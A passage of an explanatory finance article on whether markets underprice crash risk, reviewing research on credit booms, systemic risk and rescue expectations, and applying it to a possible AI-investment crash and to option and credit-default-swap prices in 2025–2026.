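| Loss | 21 | 43 |
| Capital left | 79 | 57 |
| Permitted position after the fall | 84 | 61 |
| Shares the fund must sell | 2 | 110 |

The fund that had traded in calmer markets loses twice as much but has to sell about 70 times as much. If many funds follow similar rules, their sales push prices down further, which raises measured volatility and forces more sales. A 50 percent fall would wipe out the fund with the larger position and leave its lenders with a loss of 7.

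A shock does more harm when banks and funds have borrowed heavily. Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, found that the depth of a slump depended on the size of the shock and the fragility of the financial system together. They use this to explain why the collapse of the American railway company Penn Central in 1970 and the rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 had no measurable effect on the economy, while the losses of 2007 to 2009 led to a long recession.

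Heavy borrowing makes a crash more damaging, but it doesn't by itself cause markets to underprice the risk. If lenders saw the system becoming more fragile, they would charge more, and credit spreads would widen before a crisis. Krishnamurthy and Muir point out that models based only on bank balance sheets predict this, but that spreads have historically narrowed before crises. To explain why a growing risk is priced low, a model also needs to include changing beliefs.

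*Dissecting Mechanisms of Financial Crises* (Krishnamurthy and Li, 2020) presents a model in which banks amplify losses and beliefs about risk change over time. Bankers in the model do not know how likely a panic is, so they estimate it from how long it has been since the last one. After a long quiet period they borrow more, so the next panic does more damage and also leads them to raise their estimate. Without the changing beliefs, the model could reproduce the crisis and the slow recovery but not the low credit spreads beforehand.

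Whether the bankers were rational mattered much less. Krishnamurthy and Li modelled rational bankers, who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and bankers with diagnostic expectations. Both versions could match the broad pattern. The diagnostic version came closer to the size of the boom before a crisis, but the rational one fitted some other facts better. They adjusted the model's other numbers separately for each version, which made it easier for both to fit. Cheap credit before a crisis is therefore not enough to show that lenders were irrational.

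### Why short horizons matter

The value-at-risk limit in the example covers only the next month and excludes the worst 1 percent of months. A crash with a 10 percent chance of happening within a year, spread evenly, has a 0.87 percent chance of happening in a given month. The limit therefore excludes it, whether the crash would cost the fund 20 percent of its value or all of it. The fund would notice the risk only after the risk had raised measured volatility.

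Paying fund managers yearly can have a similar effect. Suppose a strategy gains 5 in a calm year and loses 60 in a crash, and the chance of a crash is 10 percent each year. The strategy loses 1.50 a year on average, before the manager's pay. If the manager takes a fifth of each year's gain and repays nothing after a loss, the manager earns a bonus of 1 in every calm year and has a 59 percent chance of collecting it five years in a row.

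Most traded options also cover only about the next year. Suppose the chance of a crash is 2 percent this year, then 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent in the following years. Traders could price a one-year put correctly using only the 2 percent, even though the chance of a crash within five years is 36 percent.

Short horizons do not necessarily make share prices wrong. An investor who plans to sell in a year has to consider what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer has to consider the one after. A distant danger can therefore lower today's price, as a crash with a known date would. This does not happen if each buyer expects the next one to be unconcerned about the danger, so short horizons distort prices most when investors also expect others to be too optimistic.

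### Did bank shareholders earn a reward for the risk?

Economists can look for underpricing by comparing how often crashes happen with what investors earn on average. If the example share's chance of a crash rises from 20 to 30 percent and investors notice, the price drops from 100 to 93.40 and new buyers still earn 6 percent on average. If investors don't notice, the price stays at 100 and new buyers lose 1 percent on average. So if investors miss the danger, we would expect more frequent crashes to come with lower average returns.

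Baron and Xiong (*Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, 2017) found this combination in bank shares, using data on 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They measured a lending boom by the growth of bank credit relative to the economy over the previous three years. They counted a crash as a drop of more than 30 percent in a country's bank shares within one quarter. The table shows how the outcomes changed when credit growth was one standard deviation higher. Excess returns are returns above the short-term interest rate. Both excess returns and the crash threshold are measured in logarithms.

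| Period | Usual chance of a crash | Change in the chance of a crash | Change in the average excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0% | +2.7 points | −3.2 points |
| 2 years | 13.9% | +3.3 points | −6.0 points |
| 3 years | 19.3% | +5.4 points | −11.4 points |

The biggest booms give the strongest evidence. When credit growth was in the top 5 percent of a country's own history up to that date, bank shares had an average excess return of −37.3 percent over the next three years. In ordinary terms, that is a typical loss of about 31 percent relative to a safe short-term asset. Investors who are unusually willing to take risks might accept a premium close to zero, but they should not knowingly accept a large expected loss. Baron and Xiong conclude that bank shareholders were too optimistic. Bank lending figures were public, and shareholders could have sold at any time.

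The estimated loss has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points either way. The biggest booms also came in clusters, which Baron and Xiong count as 19 episodes. The average loss was still statistically significant when they treated each episode as one observation. Their results held for 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Baron and Xiong used only earlier data to decide whether each boom was large, but they knew from a century of records that large booms matter. An investor in 1928 had no such records, and might have made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Investors in 2006 had less of an excuse, because they could have studied many earlier booms.

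The results also fit the argument about short horizons. Credit growth explained 2.8 percent of the variation in bank share returns over one year and 13.1 percent over three. A manager whose clients judged results every year would have struggled to show them that avoiding bank shares was a good idea. But the findings are evidence against blaming bankers' bonuses alone. If shareholders did not see the danger, bankers were not taking risks against the shareholders' wishes. Baron and Xiong doubt that stricter shareholder control would prevent the next crisis.

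Muir found weaker evidence of mispricing in whole share markets and housing. When credit growth was one standard deviation higher, later excess returns were about 2 percentage points lower for shares and 1 to 1.5 points lower for housing, compared with usual averages of about 5 percent. Crashes also became more likely. But even after very fast credit growth, the average return was about −1 percent for shares, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and about 2 percent for housing. Muir did not consider this conclusive evidence of mispricing, because even a small positive excess return rewards investors for taking risk.

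### Cheap credit and quiet markets before crises

Lenders also charged unusually little before banking crises. Krishnamurthy and Muir compared the yields of riskier and safer bonds within each of 19 countries, using data covering 150 years. In the five years before a crisis, the gap between those yields, called the spread, was about 25 to 34 percent narrower than expected given economic and credit growth, depending on the estimate. Spreads normally tended to widen as credit grew faster, but before crises they narrowed while credit boomed. This suggests that lenders were eager to lend, not just that borrowers wanted more money.

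Looking only at the years before crises can't show that the spreads were too low, because lenders may have charged just as little in many other periods that ended well. Krishnamurthy and Muir therefore also tested whether low spreads predicted later crises. Low spreads combined with fast credit growth did, but the result was considerably weaker when they used only data available at the time, and much weaker with another well-known list of crisis dates. The combination did not predict ordinary recessions.

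In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) found that the risk of a financial crisis is much higher after credit and asset prices have both grown rapidly over three years, among either businesses or households. In data from around the world since the Second World War, a crisis began within the next three years in about 40 percent of these cases, compared with about 7 percent when neither had grown unusually fast.

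An increase that large should show up in credit spreads. If a crisis would cost bondholders 20 percent of their bonds' value, the expected loss over three years rises from 1.4 to 8 percent. The annual spread would have to widen by about 2.2 percentage points to cover the difference. Before many crises, lenders instead accepted narrower spreads, which suggests they didn't know how much the odds had changed and thought they were still close to 7 percent. They may also have remembered that about 60 percent of such booms did not lead to a crisis within three years.

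Long quiet periods in share markets were also a warning sign of banking crises. Danielsson and colleagues collected share prices from 60 countries over periods of up to 211 years, which included 259 banking crises. They measured each year's volatility and compared it with the country's trend up to then. The level of volatility did not predict crises, but long periods below the trend did. The effect was largest after five years below trend, when each 1 percent of shortfall was associated with a 1.01 percent increase in the probability of a crisis.

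They also checked whether borrowing could be the link. After long quiet periods, lending grew too fast in 37 countries with data since the 1960s, and banks and other financial firms borrowed more relative to their own capital in 31 countries with data since the 1980s. This is good evidence that calm leads to more debt. It is weaker evidence that markets underprice risk, because lenders could in principle have charged for the extra risk.

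### Could investors have seen the crises coming?

Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter (2019), in *Foreseen Risks*, argue that lending booms can come before crises even if nobody makes a mistake and the lending does no harm. (Marco Grotteria is also one of the economists behind the 97 percent estimate of an AI bubble.) In their model, the yearly chance of an economic disaster varies around 2 percent, and everyone knows what it is. A disaster reduces consumption by 30 percent. The boom comes about in this way:

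1. Banks can raise money cheaply because the government guarantees their deposits. This makes a banking licence valuable for as long as the bank survives.
2. While a disaster is unlikely, a sound bank protects its licence by holding mostly government bonds.
3. When a disaster becomes more likely, the licence loses value, because the bank may fail whatever it does. Risky loans also start to offer higher returns.
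4. Banks then switch to risky loans to households. Their owners keep the gains if all goes well, and can't lose more than they have invested.
5. Companies see the same danger and invest less, so the economy slows even if no disaster happens.

A bank might start making risky loans as disaster becomes more likely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the bank's licence is worth 20, and risky loans earn an extra 0.2. On average, making the loans gains the bank 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.20, but loses it 0.02 × 20, or 0.40, in licence value, so it stays safe. Now suppose the chance rises to 5 percent, the licence's value falls to 8, and the loans earn an extra 0.6. The average gain is now 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, while the average loss is 0.05 × 8, still 0.40, so the bank makes the loans.

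Gomes and colleagues simulated 10,000 years of this economy with 1,000 banks. They built the model so that lending could not cause a crisis, yet fast growth in lending was still followed by more crises and slower economic growth. The pattern was about as strong as in the historical data. This shows that crises can follow lending booms without being caused by them. It doesn't show that lending is harmless in reality, because the model assumes that lending can't cause a crisis.

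They also point to signs that people were aware of the risk before 2008. The proportion of Americans who told a survey it was a bad time to buy a house rose from 2004 and peaked in 2007. Bank share prices were falling relative to book value, and banks were reducing their holdings of safe assets. Twelve large bank groups bought back their own shares, which makes sense for owners who want to take cash out before trouble comes.

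This evidence can be interpreted in other ways. People may call it a bad time to buy a house because houses are expensive, without expecting prices to fall. Managers will also buy back shares if they think their bank is safe and its shares are cheap. And Baron and Xiong suggest that default insurance on American banks was unusually cheap in 2006 and early 2007, which is hard to explain if investors saw a crisis coming. Gomes and colleagues accept that both explanations may be partly true, since banks could gamble more easily if some investors failed to notice.

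The larger problem for *Foreseen Risks* is that its model can explain why credit grows before a crisis but not why credit is cheap then. In the model, investors price the danger correctly, so the extra return on risky loans, called the spread, rises with the chance of a disaster. But Krishnamurthy and Muir found that spreads were unusually low before crises. Correct pricing should also have given bank shareholders a higher average return when crashes were more likely, but Baron and Xiong found a lower one.

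### Could investors simply have been more willing to take risks?

Perhaps investors knew about the danger and minded it less. Muir divides the reward for holding a risky asset into two parts:

risk premium = quantity of risk × price of risk

The price of risk is the reward investors demand for each unit of risk. In Muir's data, shares lost more than 20 percent in about one year out of ten, so the chance of at least one such loss over three years is about 27 percent. Faster credit growth raised that chance to roughly 34 percent, while the premium for holding shares fell from about 5 to 3 percent. Investors were bearing about a quarter more crash risk for two-fifths less reward, so the price of risk had roughly halved.

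Investors could be rational to accept a small premium for risk during a boom. In one well-known theory, people get used to a standard of living and fear losses most when they have little to spare above it. In good times they have more to spare, so they ask for a smaller premium. If lending booms happen in good times, credit would be cheap and returns low even if investors made no mistake.

Muir tested this by controlling for economic growth over the previous five years. Fast credit growth still predicted low returns about as well as before, so general prosperity does not seem to be the reason. The theory also predicts that markets will stay calm when investors are confident, but crashes became more likely. Investors may have been more willing to bear risk for other reasons, and Muir leaves the question open.

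The table compares the three explanations.

| Finding | Investors neglect the risk | Investors foresee the risk | Investors mind the risk less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit booms come before crises | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it if the extra borrowing makes banks fragile |
| Credit is unusually cheap before crises | Explains it | Predicts the opposite | Explains it |
| Average returns are low after credit booms | Explains it | Predicts the opposite | Explains it |
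| Bank shares lose money on average after the biggest booms | Explains it | Predicts the opposite | Can't explain it |
| Markets are quiet for years before crises | Explains it | Doesn't address it | Explains it only in part |
| Fewer Americans thought it a good time to buy a house before 2008 | Hard to explain | Explains it | Hard to explain |

Neglect of the risk explains the most, but the case for it over a greater willingness to take risks depends heavily on one finding, that bank shares lost money after the biggest booms. Rational learning is also a serious alternative. Investors who had lived through a long calm period could have reasonably but wrongly thought a crisis unlikely, which would make credit cheap and encourage borrowing. The shares are overpriced whether investors neglected the risk or learned rationally, but rational investors should be less likely to repeat the error because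 they would learn from earlier booms.

### Does this apply to a boom that companies pay for from profits?

The strongest evidence of underpricing concerns bank shares after bank lending booms, but the AI boom began differently. Large technology companies first paid for data centres mainly out of their own profits and only later borrowed heavily. Baron and Xiong's measure includes bank lending to households and non-financial companies, but not bonds held by investors other than banks. It also excludes spending that companies fund with their own cash, even if their shares are overpriced.

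The measure worked in the past partly because bank credit tended to grow along with other kinds of borrowing. Its growth had a correlation of 0.79 with growth in all credit. But a boom that companies finance from profits involves little debt, so slow growth in bank lending would not be good evidence that AI shares are safe. Baron and Xiong did find similar results for the shares of companies outside finance, but those results were less pronounced, and Muir's results for whole share markets were not clearly negative.

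Bordalo and colleagues' model of investor beliefs leaves out debt, yet investors still push the price too high because they overreact to good news about future income. AI companies have produced a lot of such news. The theory would predict a fall in prices once these companies' results improved more slowly, even if profits were still growing. However, the model assumes that investors overreact, so its fit with a technology boom can't prove that they have done so this time.

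The idea that investors neglect risk after a calm period fits AI shares less well. In January 2026, option prices implied that Nvidia's share price would typically move by 2 to 3 percent a day, so traders plainly expected it to be volatile. A fund with a value-at-risk limit would have had to keep its position small. Complacency seems more likely among lenders to the largest technology companies, because those companies' long records of high profits have given lenders little experience of losses.

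A boom with less debt should also do less damage when it ends, because fewer investors have to sell. The dot-com crash, for example, did little harm to the wider economy. But shares still fell a very long way without a banking crisis, which is what most of these studies try to predict. Someone who relied on their warning signs could miss a crash confined to technology shares.

As AI companies borrow more, the evidence from credit booms becomes more relevant. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues found the greatest danger where credit and asset prices had both grown fast, whether the borrowers were businesses or households. Their figures cover all businesses in a country, so borrowing by a few large companies might not raise the total enough to count as a boom. Krishnamurthy and Muir's work on credit spreads offers a closer comparison. If lenders charged AI companies less and less while the companies'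 debts grew, that would resemble the years before many banking crises. If lenders charged more, that would suggest they had noticed the risk, but they might still be charging too little.

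## Which losses do market prices leave out?

Market prices leave out losses to people who aren't part of the trade. An investor who buys a put option on Nvidia pays for protection against a fall in Nvidia's shares. The option's price doesn't include the wages a builder would lose if data-centre work stopped, the damage to a small company whose lender failed, or the tax revenue a government could no longer collect. Prices can also leave out some of investors' own losses if investors expect a government to cover them.

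Even an accurate price doesn't measure systemic risk, the risk that losses spread through the financial system and harm the wider economy. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on people outside the deal that causes it. Shareholders could price the chance of an AI crash correctly and earn a fair premium for bearing that risk, but workers who might lose their jobs in a resulting recession wouldn't be compensated for the risk they bear.

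### Two lenders and a fire sale

Suppose two lenders have each borrowed 100 from investors and lent it to companies that build data centres. Each lender has a 4 percent chance of failing within a year. If only one fails, the other can buy its loans at a reasonable price, and the failed lender's investors lose 40. If both fail, hardly anyone has money to buy the loans, so they are sold in a rush at very low prices, and each lender's investors lose 60. Other lenders then have to mark down similar loans and cut back their lending, which costs the rest of the economy 500.

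| | Failures are unrelated | Lenders always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both fail | 0.16% | 4% |
| Expected loss to each lender's investors | 1.63 | 2.40 |
| Expected loss to everyone else | 0.80 | 20 |

If the failures are unrelated, a lender's investors expect to lose 0.0384 × 40 + 0.0016 × 60, or 1.63. If the lenders hold the same kind of loans and always fail together, the investors expect to lose 0.04 × 60, or 2.40. Investors who charge these amounts have priced their own losses correctly. They charge about 50% more when the lenders always fail together than when the failures are unrelated, but the expected loss to everyone else is 25 times as large. Investors would also want a premium for losing money in bad times, but that would compensate only them.

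Neither lender has much reason to make its failures unrelated to the other's. Suppose one of them could do so by lending to different industries, at a cost of 1 a year. Its investors would accept 0.77 less in interest, so the lender would lose 0.23 a year. The change would also benefit the other lender's investors by 0.77 and the rest of the economy by 19.20, but the lender that made it would collect none of that.

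### How expected rescues make insurance cheaper

Governments are more likely to step in when many lenders are in trouble than when only one is. Suppose investors in the example see an 80 percent chance of a full rescue if both lenders fail, and no chance if only one does. If the failures are unrelated, each lender's investors now expect to lose 1.56, hardly less than before. If the lenders always fail together, the expected loss drops from 2.40 to 0.48, so the more dangerous pair can now borrow at lower rates.

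The rescue may still be worth it, since paying the investors 120 costs less than the 500 the economy would lose in a fire sale. But taxpayers then bear a risk that the lenders' borrowing costs mostly no longer reflect.

*Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) found signs of this in option prices from the 2007–2009 crisis. An investor could insure against a fall in American financial shares by buying either a put on an index of them or a basket of puts on the individual companies. Suppose the index consists of two banks, whose shares each trade at 100. Each bank's put has a strike of 80, and the index put has a strike of 160 for the pair. If one bank falls to 20 and the other stays at 100, the basket pays 60 and the index put pays 40. If both fall to 20, the basket and the index put each pay 120.

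The basket costs more than the index put because it never pays less and sometimes pays more. This gap in cost grew during the crisis, even though bank shares moved together much more than before, which should have shrunk it. Between 2003 and 2007 the gap never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar of insurance, but in March 2009 it was 12.4 cents. The basket then cost about 30 cents, 69 percent more than the index put, which cost about 18 cents.

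Kelly and colleagues concluded that investors expected the government to rescue the industry as a whole, though not necessarily every bank. If the government won't let the two banks' combined value fall below 120, the index put can't pay more than 40, but a put on one bank can still pay 60 if the government lets that bank fail.

The timing of the changes supports this explanation. Adjusted for changes in risk, the gap grew by 31 percent on average in the five days after announcements that made a rescue more likely, and shrank by 38 percent after announcements that made one less likely. Greater fear of a general collapse can't explain the gap, because it would lead investors to pay more for the index put, which would narrow the gap.

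In Kelly and colleagues' model, expected rescues lowered the price of insuring the whole financial sector by an average of 73 percent during the crisis. They acknowledge that the exact figure depends heavily on the model. Still, cheaper insurance is not always good news, since the price can fall because a crisis is near and investors expect a rescue.

Technology shares fell about as far in 2000–2002 as financial shares did in 2007–2009, but Kelly and colleagues found no such gap in the prices of options on technology shares. Investors apparently didn't expect a government to rescue dot-com shareholders. Hopes of a rescue therefore probably distort the price of puts on AI shares less than they did the price of puts on banks. This could change if investors came to believe that a government would not let the largest AI companies fail, and it may not apply to the banks and funds that lend to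 those companies.

### Measuring one firm's part in a crisis

No market charges a firm for the harm it does to outsiders, so economists have to estimate that harm. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) starts from the idea that a firm's failure harms the wider economy mainly when the whole financial system is short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. When the British bank Barings failed in 1995, a healthy Dutch bank took it over and the financial system kept working. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the whole system was short of capital, and companies and households found it harder to borrow.

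Their measure is called systemic expected shortfall, or SES:

SESᵢ = E[zaᵢ − wᵢ | W < zA]

Here aᵢ is the firm's assets, wᵢ is its capital and z is the fraction of assets that a lender needs as capital. A and W are the assets and capital of the whole system. The condition after the vertical line means that the system has too little capital. SES is therefore the capital shortfall a firm can expect in a crisis. If z is 8 percent, a lender with assets of 100 needs capital of 8. If it would have 3 left in a typical crisis, its SES is 5.

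Acharya and colleagues propose taxing firms for this shortfall, on top of a charge for any debts that the government guarantees:

tax = (e / c) × P(W < zA) × SESᵢ

In this formula, e is the harm to the economy from each dollar of missing capital, and c is the cost to the firm of holding capital instead of borrowing. Suppose e is 3, c is 1 and the chance of a crisis is 2 percent a year. The lender with an SES of 5 would pay 3 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.30 a year. It could reduce this amount by holding more capital or by avoiding the loans that everyone else holds, so the lenders in the earlier example would have a reason to diversify.

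Crises are too rare for SES to be measured directly, so Acharya and colleagues looked at how much a firm's shares lost on the market's worst 5 percent of days, and at its leverage, the ratio of its assets to the value of its shares. In the year to June 2007, shares in the investment bank Bear Stearns lost an average of 3.15 percent on those days, and its assets were almost 26 times the value of its shares. With z at 8 percent, the bank already had only about half the capital it needed.

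Acharya and colleagues' ranking of large American financial firms put Bear Stearns first, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. All five collapsed or needed a rescue or a buyer in 2008, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the ranking's weights after the crisis to fit what had happened. A more useful finding is that a firm's losses on the market's bad days explained much more about how much it suffered in the crisis than its own volatility did, which explained little. A firm can look safe by itself and still add a lot to a crisis if it loses money at the same time as everyone else.

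The method would be hard to apply to an AI crash because many of the funds and developers that pay for data centres have no daily share price.

### How an AI crash could spread

Shareholders would be the first to lose money in an AI crash. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 report, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, compared with about a quarter in 2022. The report also put the S&P 500 at about half the value of all the world's shares. People with ordinary index funds therefore own a lot of AI shares, even if they never chose to.

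Gita Gopinath, a former senior official at the IMF, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70 percent of a year's national output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Gopinath thought this could lower growth in American consumption by 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 3.5 cents of spending for each dollar households lost, and growth in output by 2 points, even before any fall in investment. Share prices can reflect the risk of the $20 trillion loss, but not the wages that would be lost by people who sell cars and holidays to those households.

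Bondholders would suffer next. In November, the Bank of England put the large technology companies' AI-related bonds at around 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate bonds issued in 2026, according to Morningstar. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, AI businesses were borrowing more than the British government. The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments totalled more than $4 trillion.

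EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. It is not an estimate of possible losses, because a company that has promised to rent a data centre for ten years loses nothing if it still wants the data centre. But the commitments stay the same if AI income is lower than expected, so they would then become a burden.

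Borrowing has grown even faster among riskier companies. Excluding refinancing, AI companies accounted for 41 percent of new American high-yield debt in the first part of 2026, though they made up only 1 percent of a leading index of such debt at the end of 2025. The Bank of England also cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025. In private credit, investment funds lend directly to companies, so the loans have no public market price.

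Much of the debt is owed by separate companies, each set up to own one or more data centres. Suppose such a company borrows 80 to build a data centre that costs 100, and rents it to a hyperscaler. If the hyperscaler leaves when the lease ends, with 60 still unpaid and the building worth 35, the lenders lose 25. The hyperscaler loses nothing unless it guaranteed the debt. In INSEAD's *Are We in an AI Bubble?*, the finance professor Boris Vallée worries that technology companies are designing deals to limit their own losses in this way, which would leave the financial system with the rest.

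Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, but a data centre that can't run the latest chips could well become outdated and lose value much sooner. The chips are a bigger problem, because they wear out or become outdated quickly and lenders prefer long loans. The Bank of England cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI companies may need more than $2 trillion for chips alone over the next five years.

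If several developers failed together, their lenders would be selling similar buildings to the same few buyers, as in the fire-sale example. Some private credit funds for ordinary investors already limited withdrawals in 2026, after many clients asked for their money back. The IMF thought the impact on the financial system was probably contained, because only some types of fund promise withdrawals that they can't easily cover from their loans. But banks lend to investment funds, so losses could still reach the banks.

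Suppliers that finance their own customers could spread the losses further. INSEAD's finance faculty give the example of Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to build data centres with Nvidia chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests 100 in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, and the chipmaker makes a profit of 50 on the sale. If investors expect this to continue every year and value the company at 20 times its profit, the deal adds 1,000 to the value of its shares. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its stake of 100, and its shareholders lose the 1,000 as well. The arrangement is harmless if the developer has enough paying customers, since it would have bought the chips anyway.

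Hedge funds that have borrowed to buy AI shares could also spread losses to unrelated markets. A fund that has to repay its lenders sells whatever it can, often government bonds. In November the Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified recent swings in AI shares by cutting their borrowing, and it warned that a more severe shock could lead them to sell government debt. Those sales would raise government borrowing costs, which taxpayers would bear even if they owned no AI shares.

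### What a crash could do to output

Companies would probably also cut investment, adding to the damage Gopinath estimated, and other countries would share the losses. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. A halt to data-centre building would hurt the mostly East Asian companies that make this equipment. The IMF's economists thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas. Their forecast of 3.1 percent world growth in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 assumes that the boom will moderate, not collapse.

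In its July scenario, the Bank of England modelled a collapse in which investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits, and American shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters. Corporate credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar weakens. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result, even though British share indices contain few AI companies.

Wider credit spreads account for about half of that damage, or 1.1 points, and lower share prices for about 36 percent, or 0.8 points. Wider spreads do so much harm because every company eventually has to refinance its debts. A British manufacturer that has never used AI would pay an extra 3.50 a year on each 100 it borrowed and might cancel a new factory, but AI shareholders would not bear those losses.

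The Bank considered this scenario no worse than those in earlier stress tests, which British banks had passed. But it assumed that the markets for American and British government bonds would keep working normally. If hedge funds had to sell those bonds quickly, the harm could be much greater.

### Why the damage might be limited

The mild recession after the dot-com crash is a good reason to think that an AI crash might do limited damage. The dot-com losses fell mainly on shareholders, who could lose money without defaulting on debts.

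AI companies also had little debt to default on, at least at the start of 2026. The five largest hyperscalers owed only 3 percent of outstanding dollar-denominated investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, and most had credit ratings of AA− or higher and little debt for their size. They also make large profits, unlike many dot-com companies. Wang and Chen add that households have not borrowed heavily to join the AI boom, unlike in housing bubbles.

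Some of what the companies have built would remain useful after a crash. Vallée notes that dot-com companies spent a lot on marketing, which was worth nothing once they had failed, whereas someone else can take over a data centre. This argument is more convincing for buildings and power connections than for chips, which may be out of date by the time a buyer appears.

The largest companies' financial strength protects lenders only where those companies have promised to pay. Wang and Chen distinguish the hyperscalers from data-centre developers, which may be unable to get enough electricity and can't be sure how long their buildings will stay useful. A lender to a developer can lose money even if the developer's tenant is a hyperscaler.

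Governments and central banks may also have less room to help than they did after the dot-com crash. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent in 2001. In late 2026, high energy prices were pushing up inflation and interest rates, and the Bank of England warned that rising government debts were making countries less able to respond to shocks.

The comparison with the dot-com crash also weakens as AI companies borrow more. Between December 2025 and July 2026, forecasts of the hyperscalers' investment in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the companies' spare cash was shrinking. If they borrow much of the difference, a crash in a few years could do far more damage than the same fall in share prices would have done in 2025.

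## What have markets charged for the risk of an AI crash?

When American shares reached their record in October 2026, insurance against a general fall in the market was cheap, but insurance on the debts of the weaker AI borrowers had become very expensive. Most of the rise in the cost of insuring shares came in November, after the big falls had started.

### How to read the price of protection

The VIX is a yearly volatility figure calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options that cover the next 30 days. Multiplying it by 0.287, the square root of 30/365, gives the typical move over those 30 days. At a VIX of 15, that move is 4.3 percent, so the index should end the period within 4.3 percent of where it started about two-thirds of the time. A one-month put struck at the current index level then costs very roughly 1.7 percent of the sum insured. Someone who renewed it every month would spend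 about a fifth of that sum in a year, before any payouts.

The VIX measures expected movement in either direction, as Duprey (2026) points out in *Cboe Volatility Index (VIX) Drops 34% in a Week*. Wars, elections and interest rates affect it as much as AI does. It can also drop while shares are falling. In *“Spot Down, Vol Down” as Investors Monetized Hedges*, Xu (2026) attributes one such drop, in mid-March 2026, to investors cashing in protection they already owned.

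Skew is a more specific gauge of crash fears. It compares the implied volatility of low-strike puts with that of options near the current price, so it rises when investors pay extra for protection against a large fall. Analysts usually quote it as a percentile. A reading in the 99th percentile means skew is higher than it was on 99 percent of the days in the comparison period, often the past year.

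The number of puts traded is less useful, since every trade has a seller as well as a buyer. Cboe, the Chicago exchange company that runs the VIX, had just launched options on an index of ten big companies when technology shares sold off. Its *Expected Stock Dispersion Falls to Near 1-Year Low* reports that puts outnumbered calls by more than two to one that day, but that 58 percent of the trading was selling, mostly by institutions taking profits.

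For debt, the price of a credit default swap is a yearly fee in basis points, where 100 basis points are 1 percent of the debt insured. A rough rule turns the fee into a yearly probability of default:

probability ≈ s / (1 − R)

Here s is the fee and R is the fraction of their money that lenders would recover. With a fee of 300 basis points and a recovery of 40 percent, the probability is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5 percent a year. Like the probabilities from options, it is risk-neutral and therefore usually too high. Fees can also rise because a company is issuing new debt or more people want to hedge, according to J.P. Morgan in EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall* (2026).

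### Expensive protection in autumn 2025

A year before the sell-off, protection against a fall in share prices was expensive for such a calm market. In early October 2025 the VIX was 16.7, while the S&P 500's actual volatility had dropped to 5.9, its lowest in a year. Xu (2025), in *SPX® Options Jump to Record 74% Market Share*, put the gap between them in the 99th percentile. Skew also reached its 99th percentile that month.

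Skew had fallen steeply by 3 November, which Xu (2025), in *Hedgers Capitulate as Bullish Sentiment Rises in Options*, attributed to investors giving up their hedges and buying calls. The VIX jumped above 27 on 21 November, according to the market note *Volatility moves lower as stocks rise*, but was back near 16.5 within weeks.

OptionMetrics, a company that sells options data, found that worry in October 2025 centred on the largest companies. The ten biggest shares in the S&P 500, mostly technology and AI companies, had gained about 46 percent since the tariff shock that April, compared with about 15 percent for the rest of the index. OptionMetrics took options with five days to run and strikes moderately far from the current price, divided each option's price by the share's forward price, and removed the regular rises before earnings reports. For most of the year this measure moved together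 for the ten shares and the index, but in October it climbed steadily for the ten shares and stayed roughly flat for the index.

OptionMetrics reads this as investors pricing in more risk of a crash in the shares that had led the market. That is plausible, but five-day options reflect traders' fears for the coming week, not for the next few years. The index measure also stayed flat, which suggests that traders were more worried about trouble at one company or another than about a joint collapse. The five largest companies made up about 30 percent of the S&P 500 by then, so if all five fell by 30 percent, the index would lose 9 percent even if no other share moved. Traders who feared that should have paid more for index puts as well.

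### False alarms and calm in 2026

The VIX was back at 14.5 in January 2026, close to its lowest in a year (Xu 2026, *Defensive Positioning Beneath a Calm Vol Market*). Its biggest swings that spring had little to do with AI. It passed 30 on 30 March, during the American war with Iran, and then fell 7 points in a week on hopes of a ceasefire (Xu 2026, *Volatility Falls on Ceasefire Hopes, Yet Caution Remains*).

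Comparing technology shares with other shares removes much of this noise. Cboe's *Week of 6/8/2026* (2026) reports that in early June the gap in implied volatility between the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, mostly in technology, and the S&P 500 was the widest in four years. By mid-July, options on small American companies implied a volatility of 19 percent, 6.6 points less than options on the Nasdaq-100. Small companies' shares are normally more volatile, by 1.4 points on average. Cboe's *Week of 7/20/2026* (2026) attributes the reversal to concern about AI. Investors had also started to insure against a wider fall, and skew on the S&P 500 rose from the 14th to the 82nd percentile in a week.

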